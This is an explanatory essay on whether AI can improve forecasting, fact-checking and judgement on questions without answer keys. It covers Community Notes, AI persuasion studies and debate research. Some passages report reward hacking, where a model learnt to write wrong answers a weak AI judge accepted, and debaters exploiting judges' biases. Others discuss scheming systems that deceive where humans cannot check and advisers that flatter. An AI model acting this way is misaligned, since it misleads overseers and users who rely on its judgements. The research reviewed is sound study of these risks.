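A single probability often gives decision-makers little to act on. De Neufville argues that they need to know why an outcome is likely, what would change its chances and how the alternatives compare. They may also start with a question too vague to score. Forethought has sketched a tool for "ambient superforecasting", which would work like a search engine. In the mock-up, a user asks how good British AI will be in two years. The tool turns this into several measurable questions, forecasts each one and explains how the answers might differ from what the user had in mind. Forethought thinks a basic version could already be built.

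Policy questions usually call for a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of one event if another happens, such as the chance of a stock market crash if a certain party wins the next election. Several AI forecasting companies already offer conditional forecasts, but prediction markets rarely do, partly because they must refund every bet if the condition is not met.

Nobody has yet shown that AI is as good at conditional questions as at ordinary ones. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested this around November 2025 and found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, seemingly because they misunderstood the idea. Experts told Alexander that AI was probably still behind the best superforecasters on these questions, and that a better measurement was a few months away. Conditional forecasts are also harder to check, because if a government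 rejects a policy, nobody finds out whether the forecast for that policy was right.

Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose a government wants to know whether pausing AI development would make a serious accident less likely. Suppose also that there is a 20 per cent chance that alarming warning signs will appear, and that the government has an 80 per cent chance of pausing if they appear and a 5 per cent chance if they don't. A pause would always cut the risk of an accident by a third.

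| | Accident risk with a pause | Accident risk without a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Warning signs appear | 20% | 30% |
| No warning signs | 2% | 3% |
| Conditional forecast | 16.4% | 4.4% |
| Causal forecast | 5.6% | 8.4% |

The conditional forecast makes the pause look disastrous because governments mostly pause when the situation is already dangerous. The overall chance of a pause is 20 per cent (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05), and warning signs precede 80 per cent of pauses. The risk given a pause is therefore 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 2%, or 16.4 per cent. The warning signs are a confounder because they affect both the decision to pause and the outcome.

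A causal forecast estimates what the decision itself would change. In it, the chance of warning signs is 20 per cent whether or not the government pauses. The risk with a pause is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2%, or 5.6 per cent, compared with 8.4 per cent without one. A minister who mistook the conditional forecast for the causal one would reject a pause that lowers the risk.

One solution is to ask for a separate forecast for each combination of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team but feasible for AI. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something similar, but he knows of no study of how well it works. The method depends on including the right factors. If ministers would pause because of secret intelligence, a public tool could not adjust for it. Adjusting for a consequence of the pause, such as developers training fewer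 large models, would hide part of the effect ministers want to know about.

The Forecasting Research Institute plans to test causal forecasts with Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*. Researchers can't replay history, but they can load a saved game, change one decision and play on, then repeat this many times with and without the change. If bankruptcy follows in 40 per cent of the replays where a player declares war and 25 per cent of those where the player keeps the peace, the true effect of the declaration is to raise the risk of bankruptcy by about 15 percentage points. The researchers can then compare an AI system's forecast with that figure. A game has fixed rules and far fewer factors than real politics, so success in Freeciv would show that a system understands the difference between the two kinds of forecast, but not that it could predict the effects of a real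 treaty.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Longtermists especially need good forecasts of AI itself, which help governments and researchers judge how soon they must prepare. Forecasters have a poor record here, and have mostly expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. In a tournament on existential risk, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 per cent to AI advances that later happened, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*. Experts in the field gave them 24.6 per cent.

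Recent forecasts have had the same problem. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In November an Anthropic mathematician and the company's AI model Claude proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) links to press coverage of the announcement. A 5 per cent forecast of something that happens gets a Brier score of about 0.90, more than three times as bad as the score for a 50 per cent forecast.

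One such miss is weak evidence, because events with a 5 per cent probability should happen one time in twenty. A long run of misses in the same direction is more worrying, but it is still weaker evidence than it looks, because many questions about AI depend on the overall pace of progress, and a forecaster who misjudges that pace will get many of them wrong together. Some of the experts Alexander consulted doubt that there is a special problem.

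Forecasting habits that usually help may be part of the cause. In the prompt for its own bots, Metaculus reminds them that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". That is sound advice for most questions about elections and borders, but it may be poor for questions about a technology that is speeding up its own development.

Extending a measured trend has sometimes worked better. In *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025), Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger recalled that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need 10–15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. In January 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute extended the trend in its own benchmark scores and estimated that AI would match superforecasters on dataset questions in June and on market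 questions in August. AI reached each milestone a month earlier than estimated, in May and July, so the estimates were far closer than Silver's. However, this method requires existing measurements, so it gives little help with developments that nobody has thought to track.

### Distant and unprecedented events

Scoring is least useful for rare and distant events. In the same existential-risk tournament, the median expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. Structured debate hardly narrowed the gap. These forecasts can be scored only if humanity survives. In that case, the experts' Brier score will be 0.0009 and the superforecasters' about 0.00001, a trivial difference even though their estimates differ eightfold.

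A good record on short-range questions is some evidence of skill on longer-range ones, but that skill may not carry over. Forethought notes that language models often fail to recognise when a question is unlike anything they know, and that past frequencies help least with some of the most important questions. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), a study of about a million resolved questions on four platforms found that collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened but had systematic biases in some highly consequential areas. AI systems that rely on crowd forecasts could inherit those biases.

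Forethought has sketched a scenario planner for choices that unfold over years. A user describes a situation and a possible action, and AI models play the governments, companies and other actors involved. Another model acts as "game master" and determines the result of each move. After hundreds of runs, the tool reports which outcomes were common and which decisions made the most difference. It could help people notice possibilities they had missed, even if its probabilities were unreliable.

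The probabilities would be very hard to check. Forethought points out that nobody can tell whether scenarios about 2030 were informative until 2030, and that a consistent bias in the game master would affect every run. Hundreds of runs could then give similar results and all be wrong. Developers could test the method on historical episodes (past-casting), or score the parts of a scenario that can be checked early. Neither test would fully show whether the tool had captured how events unfold or had only produced believable stories.

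Forethought's third sketch in this group describes a tool that would automate the work of analysts who piece together public information, such as company accounts and official statements, to explain what an organisation is currently doing and why. A reader could click on a news story and see several possible motives, with the evidence for each. Forethought considers it easy to generate plausible explanations but hard, and sometimes impossible, to tell from public information which one is correct. Organisations might also reveal facts more selectively once they knew that such tools were in use. Forethought therefore suggests deriving testable predictions from each explanation, so that the tool can build a track record on cases where the truth eventually comes out.

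## Can AI help people tell true claims from false ones?

Unlike forecasts, most public arguments are about things that have already happened, so the evidence often exists, but few readers have time to look for it. AI systems can do much of this searching. Since September 2025 they have also written corrective notes for posts on X, and by mid-2026 they wrote more than half of the notes that X displayed. There is now good data on how people receive these notes, but much less on how accurate they are. There is also only limited evidence that AI persuades people of truths more easily than of falsehoods.

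### One claim, five tools

Suppose a senator posts that a government study "proves" wind farms doubled electricity bills. An AI fact-checker would split this into three claims (the government published such a study, bills doubled, and wind farms caused the increase), search for evidence on each, and give a verdict with links. Forethought has sketched four other tools that could work on the same post.

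A provenance tracer would follow the claim back to the news story it came from, then to the study and its data. It would rate each source and look for circular citations, such as two websites that cite each other. A rhetoric highlighter would compare the post with the study's wording. If the study found only that bills rose in the years when wind farms opened, the tool would underline "proves" and explain the problem in one line. The senator's staff could run the same tool before posting.

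A reliability tracker would collect a senator's past statements and check whether factual claims matched primary sources, predictions came true and promises were kept. It might show that the senator is reliable on farming but not on energy. Vague statements are hard to score, so Forethought suggests averaging over the plausible readings. Politicians could also protect their scores by deleting old posts or avoiding substantive claims, so the tool would need to track that too. A note could also appear under the post, as on X.

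Forethought thinks all of these are more or less feasible with existing AI. It roughly estimates that tools cost less per reader when many people share their output. A note on a short post might cost 1 to 10 cents, which is trivial if thousands of people read it. Checking the rhetoric of everything one person reads would cost at least a dollar per hour of reading, and possibly hundreds. In provenance tracing, errors build up along the chain. A model that judged each link correctly 95 per cent of the time would get a whole chain of five right only 77 per cent of the time.

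Forethought also wants public tests of the AI systems themselves. In a "flip test", evaluators might show a chatbot the same safety record twice, once under its developer's name and once under a rival's, to see whether its judgement changes.

Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from deterring lies. People usually do better by being honest when lies are rare and others investigate them, but a liar suffers little when everybody lies. Easy fact-checking might shift a dishonest society towards honesty, because a senator who expected a correction within minutes would have a reason to read a study before citing it. But this works only if most false claims are corrected and voters believe the corrections.

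### How Community Notes chooses what to show

X's Community Notes began in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. At first a note needed 84 per cent of its ratings to be "helpful", a rule that a coordinated group could exploit.

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe a better algorithm, which favours notes that appeal to people who usually disagree. The technique is called bridging, and some opinion-mapping platforms use a version of it. The algorithm predicts each rating, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful, with this formula:

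predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

The first term, μ, is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful. The user intercept, i_u, is how generous this rater is. The viewpoint factors, f_u for the rater and f_n for the note, raise the prediction when the note suits the rater's outlook and lower it when it doesn't. The note intercept, i_n, is the helpfulness that remains after the model accounts for the other terms. It is the note's score, and X displays the note if the score is high enough. The software learns these values from past ratings. Nobody labels raters as left-wing or right-wing, but the viewpoint factor tracks politics closely.

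Suppose μ is 0.5 and every rater is equally generous, so i_u is 0. Left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1 and right-leaning raters have a viewpoint of +1. Two notes each get ten ratings, eight of them "helpful".

| | Left-leaning raters | Right-leaning raters | Note's viewpoint (f_n) | Note's score (i_n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 8 of 8 say helpful | 0 of 2 say helpful | −0.5 | 0 |
| Note B | 4 of 5 say helpful | 4 of 5 say helpful | 0 | 0.3 |

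A simple vote would give both notes the same score. The model attributes all of Note A's support to its slant, predicting a rating of 0.5 + 0 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1 from raters on the left and 0 from those on the right. Note B gets a higher score because its support doesn't depend on raters' politics.

As Li and Bakker (2026) point out in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, X's version also pulls every score towards zero, which hurts notes with few ratings most. If this had the same effect as adding five neutral ratings, Note B would score 0.20 after ten ratings and 0.29 after a hundred.

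The score measures broad approval, so a correct note that one side dislikes will stay hidden. The notes that are shown seem to be good. Wojcik and colleagues found in a survey experiment that these notes improved readers' understanding about as much as journalists' fact-checks do. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by X's team, cites two outside studies. In one, Matthew Allen and colleagues judged 97 per cent of a set of notes about Covid-19 and vaccines entirely accurate. In the other, Isaac Slaughter and colleagues found that reposts fell by 46 per cent once a note appeared.

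The algorithm doesn't stop all organised voting. The Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note on one of the channel's claims as unhelpful. The note had earned "helpful" status within about three hours and lost it about a day later. CJR found at least twenty similar appeals by that channel and one other.

### Notes written by AI

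X now lets AI systems propose notes, but only people can rate them. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had proposed this division of labour. The largest AI writer, which X built itself, starts with posts that users have flagged or asked the chatbot Grok to check. A model estimates which of these posts could get a helpful note. Two versions of Grok then research the post and write drafts, and other models reject drafts that have weak sources or correct something trivial. Once a note is up, the software checks its ratings every minute and withdraws it if it looks likely to fail.

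In June 2026 this one system wrote 41 per cent of all proposed notes and 52 per cent of those X displayed, while using only 22 per cent of volunteers' ratings, according to Miller and colleagues. X has an obvious interest in these figures, but outside analysts have also found that AI notes do well. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the US think tank R Street, found that X displayed 18.0 per cent of 31,464 AI notes written between September 2025 and March 2026, compared with 8.9 per cent of human notes.

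That comparison overstates how well AI does relative to people. In R Street's data, 17.6 per cent of human notes said that a post was *not* misleading, and X never displays such notes. Leaving them out raises the human rate to about 11 per cent. Human volunteers and AI writers also cover different posts, and the volunteers spend a lot of effort on cryptocurrency scams that AI writers mostly ignore.

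Li and Bakker made a fairer comparison by running their own AI writer for three months and comparing its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X displayed 13 per cent of the AI notes and 18 per cent of the human notes. But at that time AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so most of the human notes came first and had longer to collect ratings. In individual ratings, politically moderate raters scored the AI notes about 10 percentage points higher. This advantage shrank towards both political extremes, and faster on the right. People who rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post gave them the same rating 71 per cent of the time. When the ratings differed, they slightly favoured the AI note, rating it higher 54 per cent of the time.

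AI has sped up the writing of notes more than their approval. X's system wrote the first note on 60 per cent of the posts that it and another writer both covered. In R Street's data, more than 70 per cent of both AI and human notes had no verdict, because they had too few ratings or drew support mainly from one political side. Notes that got a verdict typically waited about six hours for it, whether people or AI wrote them. X has also tried having people suggest improvements to AI drafts. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examines 19,146 versions of such notes and finds that the suggestions made them more helpful. Even so, X displayed these joint notes less often than notes by people or AI alone, largely because too few volunteers took part.

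Volunteers' main complaint about AI notes is that many are unnecessary. In R Street's data, volunteers gave "Note not needed" as a reason for half of their unfavourable ratings. For example, one AI note correctly explained where a meme character came from, but the post was a joke.

Errors can also spread before anyone votes on them. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a draft AI note claiming that a video of a large protest in Boston was from 2017. The video was new, and volunteers never approved the note, but screenshots of it circulated and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post that no longer exists.

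The most serious objection is that very few operators now write most of the corrections. The news site Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 per cent of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. X replied that people clearly value these notes. Volunteers can still reject any note, but they can't approve a correction that nobody proposes, so the operators' choice of topics and languages affects which claims get checked.

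Miller and colleagues describe AI notes as an addition to human ones, but their figures suggest that AI notes also replaced some human notes. The number of displayed notes rose by 86 per cent between September 2025 and September 2026. If X's AI writer still had its 52 per cent share at the end of that period, the number of displayed notes from everyone else had fallen by about a tenth.

### Accuracy and coverage

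Ratings can't show whether AI notes are more accurate than human ones. In Li and Bakker's data, raters who disliked a note called it incorrect about as often when AI wrote it (24 per cent) as when a person did (23 per cent). The AI notes did better on sources and neutral wording.

The best direct test concerns Grok's replies to users who ask whether a post is true. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, report that Thomas Renault and colleagues gave 188 posts to three professional fact-checkers. Grok 3, now an old model, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 per cent of the time, almost as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3 per cent). But this is a low bar, because the fact-checkers disagreed so often. Their disagreement also means there is often no agreed answer to train or test a fact-checker against.

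Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests for Grok to check a post, made in January and February 2026. X displayed a note on only 3.3 per cent of the posts in their final sample. *Asking Grok* (2026) also found little overlap between the posts people ask about and those that receive notes. Many of these posts needed no correction, since of the posts on which it gave a clear verdict, Grok judged 51 per cent true. But even if half the posts were false and every displayed note was on a false one, only about 7 per cent of the false posts had a visible correction, far too few for the deterrence that Forethought hopes for. Grok answered most of the requests, but only 30 per cent of its answers named or linked to a source, so readers usually had to trust Grok.

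The high share of true posts also matters because people can go wrong by doubting something true as well as by believing something false, and fact-checkers mostly address the second mistake. Wack and Warren cite survey experiments by Emma Hoes and colleagues in which fact-checks reduced people's belief in false information but also made factual information seem less credible. In Wack and Warren's sample, contributors wrote 2,981 notes confirming posts, but X could not show any of them. Letting such notes appear would be a simple improvement.

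An inaccurate AI fact-checker can be worse than none. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) reports an experiment in which 2,159 Americans saw 40 political headlines, half of them true. ChatGPT's fact-checks could make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones. Current models are much more accurate, but the experiment suggests that people may not ignore an AI system's mistakes.

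### Does AI persuade better when it is right?

Finnveden hoped that AI would become better at persuading people of true claims than of claims in general. A reasonable argument for this is that true claims have more evidence behind them, and AI can find and explain that evidence with little effort. But a liar can invent whatever evidence would be most convincing, and few people can check it during a conversation.

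Earlier experiments had shown that AI could talk people out of believing conspiracy theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could talk people into these beliefs as well as out of them, in an experiment with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as a government plot to control people with aircraft trails, and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. About nine in ten of the theories were false. Participants then discussed their theory with an AI model that the researchers had told to argue either for or against it, and rated their belief again.

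| Model | Rise in belief when AI argued for the theory | Fall in belief when AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

True claims had no consistent advantage over false ones unless the researchers asked the AI to be accurate. People rated the unrestricted GPT-4o's arguments for the conspiracy as stronger than its arguments against it. But debunking produced large changes of mind more often, moving 16 per cent of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent when the AI promoted the theory.

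Instructing the AI to be accurate removed about two-thirds of its power to mislead and hardly affected its power to correct. In about 15 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, the model didn't do so, and often argued against the theory as it laid out the facts. Even without this instruction, GPT-5.2 promoted the theory in only 21 per cent of the conversations where the researchers asked it to, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points on average. So developers can build a model that favours the truth, although Claude, Gemini and Grok nearly always promoted the theory when asked.

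Checking claims one at a time would miss some of the deception, because an argument can mislead using only true sentences. Even after the instruction, GPT-4o raised belief by about 5 points in its most accurate conversations, by picking suggestive facts and leaving out context. The models that made the most false claims were also not the most persuasive. When promoting theories, Claude made false claims 41 per cent of the time and Gemini 89 per cent, yet Claude raised belief more. Rhetoric highlighting is supposed to address arguments that are misleading even though each sentence is true.

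Two other results are more encouraging. When a second AI conversation corrected the false claims, belief in the theory dropped below where it had started. However, the correction came immediately and people were told that the first AI had misled them, which would rarely happen outside a laboratory. People were also more careful about what they would post. The share who would publicly post in support of the theory fell by 24 percentage points after a debunking conversation, but rose by at most 9 points, depending on the model, after a promoting one. These were mock posts, but the results suggest that falsehoods may spread less easily between people than the changes in private belief imply.

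Political persuasion gives more reason for concern. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), which reported a much larger set of experiments, found that the training and prompting methods that made AI more persuasive also tended to make its claims less accurate. The false claims may not be what persuaded people, since a model pushed to produce more facts may simply make more mistakes. But training a model only to persuade will probably make it less truthful. The stakes are also rising as AI becomes more persuasive, which helps whichever side uses it. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

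The asymmetry supporters hope for therefore exists only under certain conditions. It appears when a model uses only accurate arguments, and perhaps when people hear a correction soon afterwards or have to defend a claim in public. It also depends on the model having correct information, which is easier to ensure for aircraft trails than for a disputed forecast about AI. Debate between AI systems might help on harder questions by giving each side an incentive to expose the other's errors. None of this protects people if a company removes the instruction to be accurate or covertly slants its chatbot's answers.

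## Can AI be trusted on questions whose answers cannot be checked?

Many choices that concern longtermists depend on questions that no fact-checker could settle. A parliament deciding whether to protect digital minds needs to know whether they are conscious. Countries dividing up other star systems need a view of what would be fair. Such questions may have right answers, but they lack a ground truth, meaning an independent way to establish whether an answer is right. Developers therefore have no such check to use when training or testing a system. Long-range forecasts are a milder case, because they can eventually be checked, though usually too late to help.

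Forethought thinks most tools can become fairly useful even if this problem isn't solved, because the general models they are built on already make sensible judgements. It expects trouble when developers try to make the tools excellent.

### Learning to satisfy

Developers improve a language model partly by scoring its answers and adjusting it to make high-scoring answers more likely. They can score a computer program by running it, but a moral argument has to be scored by a person or another AI system, and neither has an answer key. An argument that makes people feel they have understood something will score well even if they haven't. As Forethought puts it, the difficulty is to say what makes a clarification "actually clarifying, rather than just satisfying".

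An experiment at Google DeepMind shows how this can go wrong. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems using scores from a weaker AI judge instead of the answer key. The judge's scores kept rising, but the share of correct answers peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell, because the model had learnt to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. The researchers could detect the decline only because they had the answer key. On ethical questions, which have no answer key, the rising scores would have looked like progress.

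Forethought calls the resulting danger epistemic misalignment, meaning that a tool steers beliefs towards something other than the truth in ways its users cannot detect. Its example is a society that takes bad philosophical advice and hands the universe over to digital minds that are not conscious. The new civilisation might appear to flourish, with nobody to experience it. The opposite mistake would be to deny moral concern to digital minds that can suffer. Neither mistake requires a power-seeking AI system, but Forethought adds that such a system could mislead people on exactly the questions whose answers they cannot check.

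### Why philosophy could fall behind

Forethought credits this concern to Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography. Dai's essay *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* compares philosophy to a famous weakness of early image generators, which drew convincing landscapes but gave people six fingers. Good pictures of hands were scarce in the training data, as good philosophy is. Developers could fix the hands because they could photograph more of them, anyone could spot an extra finger, and anatomy is well understood. Nobody can quickly produce more good philosophy or easily tell whether an AI system is getting better at it, and how philosophy makes progress (the subject of metaphilosophy) is not well understood. Dai later noted that AI had become much better at drawing hands, which fits the argument because good feedback on hands was available.

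Dai thinks AI systems learn less from each example than people do and make up for it with far more examples. On this view, they become superhuman at games, mathematics and programming, where data and feedback are plentiful, but lag in philosophy and long-range strategy. *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Forethought's 2026 interview with Dai, discusses whether this lag is inevitable. If it is, AI will keep producing new technologies faster than anyone works out how to use them wisely.

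A commenter on Dai's essay objected that people would notice if AI were bad at philosophy and would not rely on it, just as nobody would employ AI mathematicians who were bad at mathematics. Dai replied that AI systems might become so persuasive that people could not defend themselves against bad arguments. People might also use new technology to make their present values permanent, as a show of loyalty to a religion or ideology. That would be irreversible, whereas governments can probably recover from a bad economic policy. The comparison with mathematics seems to me to favour Dai, because people can recognise bad mathematics by checking it.

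*Can AI do philosophy?*, a 2026 guest post for Forethought by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog, is more hopeful. It points out that evolution selected people for reproduction and gave them philosophical ability as a by-product. Training AI to reason well in general might also produce that ability. The post gives about 60 per cent odds that the world could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions, and considers it likely that AI will at least come closer than people do. It concedes that better reasoning might only make a system's beliefs more consistent, so a system with the wrong starting points would stay wrong.

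AI is already a useful assistant to philosophers. Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros argue in *Metaphilosophy* that AI tools could affect the field as much as the invention of writing did. If the job of philosophy is to clarify language, as Wittgenstein thought, AI may soon match the best people at it. But clarifying the question about digital minds would not settle how a parliament should vote on it. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Joe Carlsmith expects AI systems to face philosophical questions that humans can't answer for them, and an assistant's skills will not be enough for those questions.

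### Would good advisers tell people to stop?

In a comment on Dai's *Increasing AI strategic competence as a safety approach* (2026), Ben Goldhaber argues that sound advice from AI could prevent the worst outcome even if the deeper questions stay open. He supposes that people turn to AI advisers they trust, that the advisers deserve this trust because they use reliable methods, and that different advisers have enough in common to trust one another's reasoning. Under those conditions, if an uncontrolled intelligence explosion really is dangerous, the advisers will say so, and humanity can coordinate around the warning. An adviser could give this warning without having solved ethics, because it would only need to recognise that nobody has solved it.

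Goldhaber lists several ways this could fail. Developers have a commercial reason to train their models not to voice concerns about AI development. Advisers might flatter their users instead of serving their long-term interests the way a good doctor would. And different groups might listen to different advisers, so that some slow down while others race ahead. Goldhaber says this last failure would turn a stag hunt, in which everyone does best by cooperating as long as they expect the others to cooperate, into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by defecting whatever the others do.

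Dai proposes making AI better at strategy, so that it can recognize the danger and help people arrange a pause. Dai suspects this is easier than teaching it philosophy, because the goal is clearer and AI can build on skill at smaller strategic problems. The approach could backfire, since a misaligned system with better strategy could take over more easily. Another commenter objected that many people already think building superintelligence now is a bad idea but still cannot coordinate the world to stop.

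Dai asked Goldhaber whether anyone could improve AI's reasoning in fields with little data without also making AI much more capable in general and, if not, how people working on good reasoning would avoid succeeding too early. Goldhaber agreed that the work would need a change in how AI learns, a large investment in examples and feedback for hard-to-score reasoning, or elaborate scaffolds around existing models. Goldhaber hopes that scaffolds, including structured debate, will be easier to steer than the models and less likely to increase the models' raw abilities. That preference is reasonable, but it makes the case depend on whether the scaffolds work.

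### Debate before a judge

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. It works like this:

1. Two AI debaters receive a question and argue for opposite answers.
2. Over several rounds, each attacks the weak points in the other's case.
3. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, picks the winner.
4. If developers are using debate for training, they reward the winner, so the debaters learn whatever wins.

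The method relies on lies being harder to defend than to refute. Researchers usually compare it with "consultancy", in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that debate helped weaker judges when only the debaters could read the relevant text. The advantage shrinks when the judge can read it too, so part of the benefit came from debaters finding the right passage. That part would not carry over to philosophical questions, which have no such passage to find.

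Later experiments tested people who already had opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people, half of them sceptical of the scientific mainstream, to judge claims about Covid-19. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for several experiments on unfamiliar scientific topics and also tested AI judges. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50 per cent.

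| Judges and questions | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| People, Covid-19 claims | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| People, unfamiliar science | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, unfamiliar science | 85.3% → 78.9% | 84.4% → 76.6% |
| GPT-5.2, unfamiliar science | 84.8% → 90.4% | Not tested |

Debate helped human judges in both experiments, but some of the 2026 gain may be a drift back towards 50 per cent, since those judges began below chance and finished only a little above it. Combining several people's verdicts, with more weight for confident ones, raised accuracy to 65.3 per cent. Results for AI judges varied by model.

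The results for single advisers give reason to worry about ordinary chatbots. In the Covid-19 experiment, only 49 per cent of people who started with the right answer still had it after the adviser argued for the wrong one. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that when people were unsure, AI was equally persuasive in arguing for truths and falsehoods. People should usually be unsure about philosophical questions.

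Having a second AI argue the other side does not fully protect people from being misled. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories. In most of the debates, they had rewritten one side's speeches to exploit common weaknesses in human judgement. This moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether it was right or wrong, and only 30 per cent of people could tell which side had been rewritten. They had kept only rewritten debates that changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so ordinary debates may distort judgement less. However, training debaters to win would select for the same tricks.

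Kenton and colleagues tested such training in the DeepMind experiment by adding a critic that argued against each solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and then held up instead of collapsing. Training with the answer key reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed a little under half the gap. But in early runs the critic wrote increasingly long attacks and won almost every debate, because length swayed the judge. The researchers had to cap critiques at 150 words or fewer, and they think debate training probably leads to fooling the judge unless developers restrict the debaters.

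*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for the mixed results. On programming and logic problems, debate helped in three of five pairings of stronger debaters with weaker judges. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. This is discouraging for philosophy, because a judge can test whether a program fails on a certain input but has no comparable test for whether a machine lacks consciousness.

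### Breaking arguments into parts

A judge who cannot assess a whole argument may be able to assess its pieces. Suppose an AI adviser recommends legal protection for a certain kind of digital mind. Its case might break down as follows:

1. The system has internal states that work like pain in animals.
2. In animals, states of this kind go with suffering.
3. A machine with the same kind of states would suffer too.
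4. Beings that suffer deserve legal protection.

Researchers could investigate the first claim by examining the system, and biologists have evidence on the second. The third and fourth are still philosophical questions. Breaking up the argument has not settled it, but people now know where they disagree and can ignore eloquence on the other points.

The same idea can be used to train models. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes iterated amplification, in which developers combine answers to easier questions into an answer to a harder one, then train a model on the result. Owain Evans and Goldhaber ran an early experiment along these lines, in which relay teams worked on mathematics problems. A dishonest system could divide an argument so that every piece looks plausible and nobody can find the flaw. Theorists have designed forms of debate to reduce that risk, but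 their proven guarantees hold only under formal assumptions about the judge and the debaters.

### Practising on questions with known answers

Another approach is to test which methods help people reach the truth on questions that researchers can score, then use those methods on questions they can't. In a 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden suggests using forecasts of the next one to twelve months as a "lab". AI systems would advise people in different ways, and the outcomes would show which kinds of argument had helped. Finnveden wants lessons that people can understand, such as whether arguments from analogy tend to work. Such lessons might carry over to harder questions, whereas nobody could say why a 100,000-word prompt had worked or whether it would work again. A separate team would try to make the AI as subtly misleading as possible. If this fooled people, they should assume that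 a scheming system could also fool them about the distant future.

The researcher Carl Shulman proposes a version for much more capable AI, which Bentham's Bulldog considers arguably the most promising plan. Developers would train several systems with different "epistemic constitutions", or rules for how to reason. One constitution might give more weight to intuitions about particular cases, and another to simple theories. The developers would see which system did best in mathematics, science and forecasting, then ask it about ethics. The obvious weakness is that simplicity might be a good guide in physics but a poor one in morality. A misaligned system might also give honest answers only where people could check them.

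Bentham's Bulldog also describes an "escalating ladder", in which philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, the best systems grade the next generation, and so on. This assumes that good philosophy is easier to recognise than to produce. That is plausible for books by human philosophers, who did not use trial and error to find arguments that exploit one reader's weaknesses. The DeepMind judge could also recognise good solutions until training taught the model to exploit the judge's mistakes. Each generation could pass its errors to the next, and Forethought says it has no clear picture of how to make sure the errors shrink.

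### Testing an adviser's habits

Testers who cannot score an AI's conclusions can still examine how it reaches them. Forethought has sketched a public set of tests for "epistemic virtues" such as calibration, clarity and resistance to flattery. Some of these tests still require known answers. In "pedantic mode", for instance, software would list every claim a careful reader could take from an answer and check each against sources. A system would lose points for a sentence true on one reading and false on another.

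Other tests don't need an answer key, so they are better suited to ethics. In a flip test for flattery, testers would ask the system for the same judgement twice, switching which verdict would please the user. If the system's verdict switched to match, it was not judging the question on its merits. But passing the test would not show that a system's verdicts are right, because a system that always denied that machines could be conscious would pass even if it were wrong.

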